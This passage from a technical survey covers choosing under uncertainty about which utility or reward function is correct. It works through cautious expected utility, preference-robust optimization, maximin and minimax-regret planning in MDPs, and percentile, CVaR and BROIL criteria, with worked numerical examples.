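| A: 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The exponential function gives the lowest value for B, while the power function gives the lowest values for C and D. If one function gave the lowest value for every lottery, the person would behave like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with that function.

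Their theorem replaces independence with an axiom called negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it must remain at least as good when we mix both with any third lottery in the same proportions. A sure amount that is preferred to a lottery, however, can stop being preferred after mixing, because it is no longer certain. Preferences have the certainty-equivalent form exactly when they satisfy this axiom, rank lotteries consistently and continuously, and favor more money over less. Maccheroni's rule was not designed to explain this attraction to certainty, since under his rule even a sure outcome can have several values.

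But the utility functions in this theory differ only in how they treat risk. They all increase with money, so they rank sure amounts identically. In the lava example, by contrast, a sure outcome could be good under one candidate objective and terrible under another.

### Choosing a currency, or doing without one

When outcomes have several dimensions, the cautious choice can depend on the unit used to measure value. Suppose an hour of free time is worth 10 dollars under one utility function and 30 under another. Option A gives 100 dollars and option B gives 5 hours. In dollars, A is worth 100 under both functions and B is worth 50 or 150, so the cautious choice is A. In hours, B is worth 5 under both and A is worth 10 or about 3.3, so the cautious choice is B. The good used as the unit looks safe because all the functions agree on its value in that unit.

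Something similar may explain why people often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) traces both this endowment effect and loss aversion to caution under uncertainty about which utility function to use. Someone who thinks a mug could be worth anything from 3 to 8 dollars might refuse to buy it for 5, since it could be worth only 3, and also refuse to sell it for 5, since it could be worth 8.

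Where there is no suitable currency, designers can choose a good and a bad reference outcome that every candidate function ranks in the same order. For each function, they then compare an option with a gamble between the two outcomes, and measure the option by the chance of the good outcome that makes the gamble equally good. This is the same as scaling each function so that the bad outcome has utility 0 and the good one has utility 1.

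In the earlier example, X scores 10, 8 and 0 under the three functions and Y scores 5, 5 and 4. Suppose the good reference outcome scores 20, 10 and 5 and the bad one scores 0, 0 and −5. If we rescale each function so that the bad outcome scores 0 and the good one scores 1, X scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 and Y scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, so maximin picks X. Adding a constant to a function or multiplying it by a positive number no longer affects the choice, because the reference scores change in the same way. But different references can change it. If the good outcome scores 20, 10 and 20 and the bad one scores 0 under all three functions, X scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0 and Y scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2, so maximin picks Y. Designers still have to choose the references, but they can discuss actual outcomes instead of arbitrary units.

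### Preference-robust optimization

In Maccheroni's theory and in cautious expected utility, the set of functions describes how a person makes choices. Operations researchers instead assume that the person has one true utility function, and use the set to represent an analyst's partial knowledge of it. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) consider every utility function that agrees with what the analyst knows, such as which of two lotteries the person prefers or that the person is risk-averse, and optimize for the worst of them. This approach later became known as preference-robust optimization.

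Worst-case choice over utility functions extends second-order stochastic dominance, an older idea in which one lottery beats another if it is at least as good under every increasing, risk-averse utility function. Many pairs of lotteries cannot be ranked this way. Each answer from the person rules out some functions, so more pairs can be ranked, and the worst-case rule chooses between the rest.

Here is a small case. Someone can have a sure 25, a 60% chance of 50, or a 40% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. We set the utility of 0 to 0 and the utility of 100 to 1, and write a and b for the unknown utilities of 25 and 50. If the person is risk-averse and likes money, a and b must satisfy

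b ≤ 2a, 1 + 2a ≤ 3b, b ≤ 1

The first inequality means that going from 25 to 50 adds no more utility than going from 0 to 25. The second means that going from 50 to 100, which is twice as far, adds at most twice as much as going from 25 to 50. The worst case for the 60% chance of 50 is the smallest possible value of 0.6b. Finding it is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard methods solve quickly. More outcomes add more unknowns, and each answer adds one linear inequality.

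| What the person has told us | Sure 25 | 60% chance of 50 | 40% chance of 100 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond risk aversion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% chance of 100 |
| Prefers a sure 50 to a 75% chance of 100 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 60% chance of 50 |
| Also prefers a sure 25 to a 60% chance of 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Sure 25 |

The first answer means b ≥ 0.75. It also raises the lowest possible value of a, because a must be at least half of b. If we plot the possible pairs of a and b, the first answer leaves three quarters of the original area and the second leaves 42.5%. Answers can only remove pairs from this set, so they cannot lower any option's worst-case score. An agent using this rule therefore has no reason to avoid a free answer, unlike the agent that paid to keep a coin covered.

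To choose among options, we still have to maximize these minimums. By a standard result called duality, each minimum equals the maximum of another linear program. When the agent chooses probabilities over a fixed list of options, we can combine the two maximizations into one linear program.

In the first row of the table, a supposedly cautious rule picks the riskiest option because of the normalization. With the utilities of 0 and 100 fixed, a straight line gives the lowest utilities for 25 and 50, so the worst case is a person who doesn't mind risk. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the same kind of normalization and notes that it does not affect preferences. This is true of each function separately, but the normalization can change which function is the worst.

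Armbruster and Delage also give a version that maximizes the lowest certainty equivalent, which leads to the opposite choice here. If the person's utility reaches its maximum by 25, the 40% chance of 100 is worth a sure 10 at most, and the 60% chance of 50 is worth 15 at most. The agent therefore takes the sure 25 without asking any questions.

### Choosing questions and handling contradictions

Well-chosen questions can narrow the set quickly. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) fixes the utilities of two outcomes at 0 and 1 and asks whether the utility of a third is above the midpoint of its possible range. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) continues research on this problem.

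The answers may also contradict each other. No utility function fits the common choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, A over B and D over C, so the admissible set is empty. If the utility of 0 is 0, the first choice requires the utility of 3,000 to be more than 80% of the utility of 4,000, and the second requires it to be less. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023), which extends the method to outcomes with several dimensions, assumes that the answers are consistent.

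Another response is to relax expected utility theory. *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2021) allows for people who weight probabilities unevenly, and treats both the weights and the values of outcomes as uncertain. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) uses a broad class of scoring functions that never score a blend of two options below the worse of the two.

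Instead of building the set from comparisons, a designer can start with a best guess at the utility function and include every function close to it, as *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* describes. The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is, much as the distance from an anchor did for sets of probabilities.

### Averaging over possible tastes

Defenders of expected utility reply to worst-case choice over tastes by giving each candidate utility function a probability. The weighted average of the functions is itself a utility function, so I can maximize its expected value. With equal weights, the sea, the mountains and the coin flip all score 0.4, so I have no reason to flip.

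Averaging over possible future tastes can also explain why people keep their options open. Cerreia-Vioglio discusses a model by Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini in which a person chooses a menu now and an item from it later, once their tastes are clear. If the person is equally likely to end up preferring the sea or the mountains, a menu with both is worth 0.6 on average, and one with only the sea is worth 0.4. Cerreia-Vioglio suggests that a cautious person may find the average too optimistic and use the worst future taste instead. The menus are then worth 0.6 and 0.2, so this person would give up more to keep both options.

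Averaging still needs a common unit. With equal weights on the linear and square-root functions, the even chance of 0 or 100 beats a sure 30, but multiplying the square-root function by 100 reverses the choice.

Certainty equivalents solve this problem for averaging too, so measuring everything in money is not a reason to prefer the minimum to the average. The gamble's certainty equivalents of 50 and 25 average 37.5, which is more than 30, so the agent takes the gamble. However, averages of certainty equivalents generally violate independence, so anyone who uses them can't rely on the usual argument for expected utility.

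The best argument for the minimum is that a person may have no settled preference to assign probabilities to. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with someone who prefers one lottery to another only when it ranks higher under every utility function in a set. This person can't compare the even chance of 0 or 100 with a sure 30. If they keep their existing preferences and choose the sure amount whenever they can't compare it with a lottery, the only consistent way to complete their ranking is cautious expected utility with the same set of functions.

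This result shows what follows from defaulting to certainty, but not that people should do so. A weighted average of the functions also preserves every comparison on which they all agree, and it satisfies independence. So being unable to compare two options does not by itself require caution. Taking the minimum requires a further preference for sure outcomes, and averaging requires weights that the person may not have.

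In preference-robust optimization there is one true utility function, so the case for averaging is stronger. Before the person in the small example answers any questions, we might treat every possible pair of a and b as equally likely. The averages are then about 0.58 for a and 0.83 for b, so the sure 25 scores 0.58, the 60% chance of 50 scores 0.5, and the 40% chance of 100 scores 0.4. The averaging agent picks the sure 25 without needing any answers, while the maximin agent needs two to reach the same choice.

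Equal weights on these pairs are arbitrary, and the sure 25 is a mistake for someone who doesn't mind risk. But its expected utility is at most 0.15 below that of the best of the three options, whereas the 40% chance of 100 can fall 0.6 short if the person has little use for anything beyond 25. The sure 25 would therefore also beat either gamble under minimax regret.

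## From 2003: computing worst-case policies in sequential decisions

So far the agent has chosen once from a short list of options. An MDP has far more options, because a policy picks an action in every state. With 10 states and 5 actions there are nearly 10 million deterministic policies, and with 90 states and 10 actions there are 10⁹⁰. Since 2003, computer scientists have developed ways to find worst-case policies without listing every policy. Most of these methods use occupancy measures.

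### Why rewards are easier than dynamics

As before, a policy with occupancy measure μ earns a total reward of Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the rewards. A list of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one equation for each state s′:

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

Here p₀(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving there after taking action a in state s. In words, the discounted time spent in a state is the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These equations are linear, so a planner can search over occupancy measures instead of policies. It then turns the solution back into a policy by dividing each state's entries by their sum, which gives the probability of each action in that state.

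Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle than uncertain rewards because they multiply along a route. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it gets through two gates. In one model of the world both gates are always open, so its reward is 1, and in another both are always closed, so its reward is 0. The average of these rewards is 0.5. But if we average the models themselves, each gate is open half the time, so the agent gets through both with probability 1/4 and its expected reward is only 0.25. Averaging two reward functions never causes this mismatch.

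To compute policies that are robust to uncertain transitions, researchers usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst-case choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. Grand-Clément shows that this assumption isn't needed for uncertain rewards.

### The linear programs

Suppose a designer has K candidate reward functions r₁ to r_K. We add one unknown, t, for the worst-case total:

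maximize t over t and μ
subject to t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_i(s, a) for every i, the flow equations, and μ ≥ 0

The variable t can't exceed the policy's total under any candidate, so its largest possible value is the lowest of those totals. With 10 states, 5 actions and 3 candidates, this linear program has only 51 unknowns.

The admissible set may also be infinite. If a designer gives bounds and comparisons, such as "lava is at least 10 worse than grass", the possible reward functions form a polytope, a region described by linear inequalities Cr ≤ d. For a fixed μ, finding the worst reward function is a linear program that minimizes μ·r over this region. By duality, the minimum equals

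max over y ≥ 0 of −d·y, subject to Cᵀy = −μ

with one entry of y for each inequality. As in preference-robust optimization, the planner can then solve a single linear program. It chooses μ and y together to maximize −d·y, subject to these constraints and the flow equations.

When the designer gives separate lower and upper bounds for each reward, maximin reduces to ordinary planning with the lower bounds. Occupancies are never negative, so every policy does worst when each reward is at its lower bound, and the upper bounds have no effect.

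Grand-Clément's notes include two general results. If the admissible set is compact (closed and bounded), some stationary policy is optimal, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Remembering past states and actions doesn't help, because every policy that uses them has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same total under every reward function. If the set is also convex, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter:

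max over π of min over r of V(π, r) = min over r of max over π of V(π, r)

So the best guarantee equals the value of the best policy under the least favorable reward function, much as Wald's minimax procedure was the best one for the least favorable prior. But several policies may be optimal for that reward function, and some of them may do badly under other candidates. An agent that plans only for the least favorable reward function may therefore fail to find the maximin policy.

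Averaging is computationally simpler because a weighted average of the candidates is itself a reward function. The planner only has to solve an ordinary MDP, and it can always find a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Later methods for percentile and CVaR criteria, and policy-gradient training against rewards correlated with a proxy, also rely on the linearity of the total reward.

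### Two opposite rewards

One of Grand-Clément's examples has a single state and two actions. Under one candidate, the first action pays 1 at every step and the second pays 0. Under the other candidate, the payments are reversed. An agent that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case total of

min(x, 1 − x) / (1 − γ)

The best choice is x = 1/2, which guarantees a return of 5 when γ = 0.9. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0. The least favorable reward function is the average of the two candidates, which gives a reward of 0.5 for either action. Every policy has a return of 5 under this average, including those that guarantee only 0.

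An agent that sees its rewards can do better. It picks its first action at random and learns from the reward which candidate is correct. From then on it takes the action with reward 1, so its expected total is 0.5 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5 under either candidate. This is consistent with the result about stationary policies, which applies to an agent that remembers states and actions but doesn't see rewards.

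The advantage disappears if the set also contains every average of the two candidates. The true reward function might then give 0.5 for either action, and the agent would get only 5 in total even if it learned this immediately. Observing rewards would help under other functions in the set, but it wouldn't raise the minimum.

Adding the averages changes nothing for an agent that can't see its rewards, because a linear function always reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner. But adding them lowers the guarantee from 9.5 to 5 for an agent that gets feedback. So a designer who is sure that one of the two original functions is right shouldn't add the averages just to make the set convex.

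The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, only the first step counts, and the rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In state A, the agent's best action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state B, it can choose a safe action that gives 0 or a risky action that gives 2t − 1. An agent that starts in B takes the safe action, because the risky one could give −1. If the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, its best policy is to take the risky action half the time in B, because that action's reward is high when A's is low. This guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always taking the safe action in B would guarantee only 0.

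But once the agent learns it has started in B, the hedge is useless. If it recomputed its policy then, it would switch to the sure 0. Like the agent with the covered coin, it has to stick to its plan to get the benefit.

### Constraint generation

These linear programs grow with the number of states and candidates. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) wanted a robot playing laser tag to reach a goal while avoiding hidden sensors. Each possible sensor placement gave a different cost function. They point out that the same method works for a welding robot that must satisfy three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. If any judge can eliminate the robot, its designers should maximize the lowest of the three scores.

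Their method uses an ordinary planner, which can find the best policy for one reward function quickly. Stated for rewards instead of costs, it works as follows:

1. Put equal weights on the candidate reward functions and start with an empty list of policies.
2. Find the best policy for the weighted average of the candidates. Stop if it is already on the list, and otherwise add it.
3. Solve a small linear program for the weights under which the best policy on the list does as badly as possible. Go back to step 2.

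This approach is called constraint generation because each new policy adds a constraint to the small program. It produces a random mixture of the listed policies, with probabilities from the dual of that program.

In the one-state example, both actions are equally good under equal weights, so the planner could return either one. If it returns the first, the small program then puts all the weight on the second candidate, under which that action earns nothing, and the planner returns the second action. With both actions on the list, the small program goes back to equal weights, and the agent can guarantee 5 by choosing each action with probability 1/2. The search stops there because no policy earns more than 5 under these weights.

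The method always reaches an exact solution because there are finitely many deterministic policies. It can also stop early with a known bound on the error. The agent can already guarantee the value of the small program, and no policy can guarantee more than the planner's best policy earns under the current weights, so the agent could gain at most the difference between the two.

The number of cost functions can also be a problem. With 100 possible locations, there are 4,950 ways to place two sensors. McMahan and colleagues developed a "double oracle" algorithm that keeps a short list of cost functions as well as a short list of policies. Each round adds the best policy against the current mixture of cost functions and the worst cost function for the current mixture of policies. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, this took 18.3 seconds, while solving the full linear program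 took 8,713 seconds. The computer was running short of memory while solving the full program, but the algorithm was also much faster on small maps, taking 1.9 seconds instead of 56.8 on a map of 54 by 45 cells.

This assumes that the robot can't tell when a sensor sees it. If it could observe its costs, it might check whether a path was under surveillance before following it. McMahan and colleagues explain that the problem would then be a partially observable MDP, in which the true cost function is hidden and the agent learns about it as it acts. Such problems are much harder to solve, which limits how far designers can use the kind of feedback that raised the guarantee from 5 to 9.5.

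### Multiplicative weights and expert demonstrations

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced the small linear program with a simple update. They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed and avoiding collisions. The weights are unknown but nonnegative and sum to 1. The worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the lowest total, so this is maximin over the k features.

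Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weighted reward and measures how much of each feature the policy collects. It then multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller for features the policy collected more of, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Features the policy collected little of therefore count for more in the next round. After T rounds, the agent picks one of the T policies at random and follows it from then on.

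If each feature lies between −1 and 1 and the planning is exact, this random choice comes within ε of the best possible guarantee when

T ≥ 81 ln k / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.9, totals range from −10 to 10. Getting the error down to 1 or less takes about 4,450 rounds with 3 features and 23,100 with 300, so multiplying the number of features by 100 multiplies the rounds by only about five. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

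If the algorithm is also given demonstrations from an expert, it maximizes the worst-case improvement over that expert. This improvement can't be negative at the optimum, because the agent could always copy the expert. Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Learned driving |
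|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | Medium speed, no collisions or off-road events |
| None | – | Medium speed, no collisions or off-road events |

An earlier algorithm that matches the expert's features reproduced the faults of both drivers. Syed and Schapire's agent did better because they specified that collisions are bad and speed is good, though not how much either mattered.

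Driving slowly without collisions would have the same worst-case score as the medium-speed policy in the last row. The collision and off-road features are at most 1/2, and the speed feature is at least 1/2, so speed never determines the minimum. The algorithm chose the higher speed because its weights never reach zero, so speed always has some influence when it plans. Grand-Clément gives an exact way to break such ties by choosing the maximin policy with the highest sum of scores. No other policy can then score higher under one candidate objective without scoring lower under another.

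*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) uses demonstrations to narrow the set of reward functions, then maximizes the worst case over those that remain. The reward is again linear in a set of features, and the remaining reward functions form a convex set, but that set may be defined by too many inequalities to write down. The method therefore uses separation oracles, which take a candidate point and either confirm that it is in the set or return an inequality that the point violates.

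An ordinary planner can serve as an oracle if, for example, the set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is nearly optimal. To test a reward function, the planner finds the best policy for it. If that policy outperforms the expert's by more than the permitted margin, comparing the two policies gives a linear inequality that excludes the reward function. With such oracles for both the agent's policies and the adversary's reward functions, standard methods can solve the maximin problem in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

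A bad expert could do more harm here than in Syed and Schapire's method. Their agent only had to do at least as well as the bad driver. An agent that assumed the bad driver was nearly optimal would discard the reward functions that penalize collisions heavily.

### Minimax regret and questions about rewards

Minimax regret is about as easy to compute as maximin when the list of reward functions is short. An ordinary planner finds the best achievable value under each function, then a linear program minimizes the largest shortfall from those values. The computation is much harder when the admissible set is a polytope, because the list would have to include every corner. If 50 rewards each have a lower and an upper bound, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

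Regan and Boutilier also used constraint generation. Their master problem is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of reward functions. The subproblem searches the whole admissible set for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the master problem's value, the policy is optimal. Otherwise they add the reward function to the list and solve the master problem again.

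The subproblem takes most of the computing time. It must find both a reward function and the rival policy that does best under it, and the rival's total reward is the product of these two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier represent the rival with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, which gives a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Allowing fractional values makes the method much faster. It may then stop before finding the best policy, but in their tests the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

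They used this calculation to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current range. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range. Another, called "current solution", also takes into account how often the minimax-regret policy or its rival visits each state-action pair, since the answer matters little if neither policy visits that pair.

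In 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the current-solution strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges of the 50 rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest ranges reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

Another test problem involved a system that divides computing resources between two servers. It had 900 state-action pairs, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered only 12% of the pairs under the regret-based method, compared with about 68% under a maximin version of the same strategy.

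The regret-based policies were also much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies. Except in the early stages, they even had higher worst-case values, which maximin policies are designed to maximize. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions, which removed the uncertainty that mattered most.

The tests put maximin at a disadvantage, however, because they bounded each reward separately, and maximin then plans only for the lower bounds. It prefers an action worth between 4 and 5 to one worth between 3 and 20, even though the first could turn out to be worth 16 less than the second, and the second at most 2 less than the first. A "no" answer lowers an upper bound and so leaves the maximin policy unchanged. Maximin might have done better with an admissible set in which the rewards couldn't all be low at once.

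### Which problems are hard

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty comes from the adversary's problem, which is to maximize a convex function of the rewards. Such a function can have a separate peak at many corners of the set of possible rewards. Under maximin, the adversary only has to minimize a linear function, which is easy.

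*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that early algorithms for minimax regret handled only uncertain rewards, and it uses sampling to handle uncertain transitions as well. When both are uncertain, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes include a proof found by OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is based on the clique problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other.

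For any network, we can build an MDP in which the agent moves once, from a start state to one of the network's points. An adversary chooses the probability of landing on each point. The reward for landing on a point is minus the total probability that the adversary has placed on that point's neighbors. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the agent's lowest possible expected reward is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. If the largest clique has three points, for example, the adversary can give each of them probability 1/3, so that every landing has a reward of −2/3. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also give a fast method for finding ω.

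The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches next and are tied to the transition probabilities. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, and the set of possible rewards and transitions is convex, compact and rectangular, the usual robust planning methods work again.

Finding the policy with the highest average return across two candidate models is also NP-hard when their transition probabilities differ. So averaging has a clear computational advantage when only the rewards are uncertain, but not in general.

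### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Some common training methods already protect against certain changes in the reward function. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions, a measure of how random they are. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) showed in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that this is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function. A predictable policy is easy to exploit in such a game, like a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

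Their later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), describes the adversary's options. For a single decision with training reward r, the adversary can choose any reward function r̃ that satisfies

log Σ_a exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

The worst candidate reward function for a policy π is r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε. Its change from r is least favorable for the actions that the policy takes most often. The policy's expected reward under this function is its original expected reward plus its entropy, minus ε. Since ε is a constant, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy also maximizes the worst-case expected reward.

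One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. We set ε to log 2, the smallest value for which the set includes the original rewards. Always taking the first action then guarantees about 1.31, and an even mixture guarantees 1.5. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62.

When there are several steps, the limit on the adversary applies on average over the states that the policy visits, so the set of reward functions depends on the policy, unlike an admissible set that a designer fixes in advance. Eysenbach and Levine also describe a smaller set that doesn't depend on the policy, and the maximum-entropy objective gives a lower bound on the worst case over that set.

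On four simulated control tasks, agents trained with the entropy term did well under the worst reward function for each policy, and agents trained without it did not. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents that did well were trained to maximize that same worst-case score. A test in which a robot had to insert a peg into a hole is more informative. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction, only the agent trained with the entropy term still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole.

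The protection may also have little to do with what worries the designer. Suppose the designer in the two-action example suspects that the first action is really worth −98 but is sure that the second is worth 1. Maximin over the two possibilities always takes the second action and guarantees 1. The maximum-entropy policy still takes the first action 73% of the time, so its expected reward is about −71 if the suspicion is correct.

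## From 2010: percentile, tail-average and soft-minimum criteria

Maximin ignores how likely each candidate objective is, so a barely credible reward function can determine what the agent does. This wastes information if the designer has a posterior over rewards, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence about what people want. Computers usually represent a posterior as a list of sampled reward functions, and applying maximin to that list makes the agent more cautious as the designer draws more samples, even though the evidence stays the same. Suppose a plan would be disastrous under one reward function, whose posterior probability is 1%. A list of 10 samples includes that function about 10% of the time, a list of 100 about 63% of the time, and a list of 1,000 almost always.

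Averaging doesn't have this defect, but it ignores how much the reward functions disagree, because planning for the average over a posterior is the same as planning for its mean reward function. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a mistake by a vacuuming robot on an unfamiliar floor pattern would do much less harm.

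### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed criteria that trade off optimistic and pessimistic views. The designer chooses a small probability ε, and the agent looks for the policy with the best value that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

maximize y over π and y, subject to P(V(π, R) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

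Here R is the uncertain reward function. If ε is 10%, the agent is 90% sure of getting at least y. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) write in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* that Delage and Mannor introduced the criterion because planning for the worst case in a set usually led to conservative policies.

The problem is tractable if the rewards have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the transition probabilities are known. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is Gaussian too, and its percentile is its mean minus a multiple z of its standard deviation. If m lists the mean rewards and Σ is their covariance matrix, the agent chooses an occupancy measure μ to

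maximize m·μ − z √(μᵀΣμ)

subject to the usual flow equations. This is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently. For ε = 10%, z is about 1.28. Suppose the agent can take either of two actions whose unknown rewards are independent, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Always taking the same action gives a 10th percentile of about 3.6. With a coin flip, the standard deviation of the expected reward falls to about 3.5 and the percentile rises to 5.5, so the agent hedges.

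The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions. With a list of samples, the agent has to decide which reward functions to disregard. If there are 2,000 equally likely samples and ε is 5%, it can disregard 100, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose them.

Hedging can also lower a percentile. Suppose three functions are equally likely and the agent wants a value it reaches with 60% probability, so two of the three functions are enough. An option that scores 0, 10 and 10 has a percentile value of 10, and so does one that scores 10, 10 and 0. A coin flip between them scores 5, 10 and 5, so its percentile value is only 5. The percentile value can therefore have many separate peaks across policies, which makes it difficult to search for a good policy.

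The criterion also ignores any scores below the percentile. In the running example, option X scores 10, 8 and 0 under three equally likely functions, and option Y scores 5, 5 and 4. At 60% confidence, X wins by 8 to 5, and would do so even if its score under u3 were −1,000. At 90% confidence, all three functions count, so the criterion becomes maximin and Y wins by 4 to 0.

One advantage of this insensitivity is that percentiles are easier to estimate from limited data. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, simulated a choice between two actions with heavy-tailed rewards, one of them better by a fixed amount. With 1,000 samples of each action, comparing percentiles identified the better action more often than comparing tail averages did, and the gap widened as the tails became heavier.

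### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average over a chosen worst fraction q of cases, so it accounts for the whole tail. Y beats X by 4 to 0 over the worst third, and by 4.5 to 4 over the worst two thirds. Over all cases, CVaR is the ordinary average, and X wins by 6 to 4.67. X overtakes Y when q is about 73%.

Sorting the cases is easy for one policy, but the order changes from policy to policy. In 2000, Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that avoids sorting:

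CVaR_q(π) = max over σ of [ σ − (1/q) E[(σ − V(π, R))₊] ]

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number σ is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by q. Raising σ by a small amount gains that amount but adds to the shortfall in every case below σ. This is worthwhile until a fraction q of the cases lies below σ, so the best threshold is the percentile. For option X with q = 2/3, the threshold σ = 8 gives a shortfall of 8 under u3 and none under the other functions. The average shortfall is 8/3, and the formula gives 8 − 1.5 × 8/3 = 4, as before.

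CVaR can also be written as the worst case over an adversary's choices, the lowest average score it can produce by changing the probabilities of the reward functions without multiplying any of them by more than 1/q. With q = 2/3, each function's probability can rise from 1/3 to at most 1/2, so the adversary puts half the weight on each of X's two lowest scores, which again gives 4. CVaR is therefore a form of Gamma-maximin with a set of distributions built around the posterior. CVaR never penalizes hedging the way the percentile does.

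### The BROIL linear program

Brown and his coauthors used this formula in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), a method for agents that learn from demonstrations. BROIL maximizes a mixture of the average and CVaR:

λ E[V(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_q(π)

With λ = 1 the agent averages, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

Suppose the posterior consists of N reward functions r₁ to r_N with probabilities p₁ to p_N. As before, we replace the policy with its occupancy measure, so its total under r_i is μ·r_i. We then introduce an unknown z_i for the shortfall under each function:

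maximize over μ, σ and z: λ Σ_i p_i (μ·r_i) + (1 − λ)(σ − (1/q) Σ_i p_i z_i)
subject to z_i ≥ σ − μ·r_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every i, the flow equations, and μ ≥ 0

The objective subtracts the shortfalls, so the solver makes each z_i as small as the constraints permit, which is (σ − μ·r_i)₊. The objective and constraints are now all linear. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula already contains a maximum over σ, so the planner can choose σ and the policy together. With 10 states, 5 actions and 2,000 sampled functions, there are 2,051 unknowns. On a laptop, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on average. But they needed the posterior first, and computing one usually requires solving an MDP many times.

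CVaR compares scores across reward functions, so, like maximin, it is sensitive to where each function's zero point is set. A second version of BROIL avoids this by subtracting the demonstrator's total reward from the agent's under each function, which cancels any constant added to that function. Brown and colleagues set the unit of each function by scaling its vector of feature weights to length 1.

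### The soft minimum

A smoother compromise gives every case some weight, with more weight for worse cases. For a policy π, the soft minimum is

S_b(π) = −(1/b) log E[exp(−b V(π, R))]

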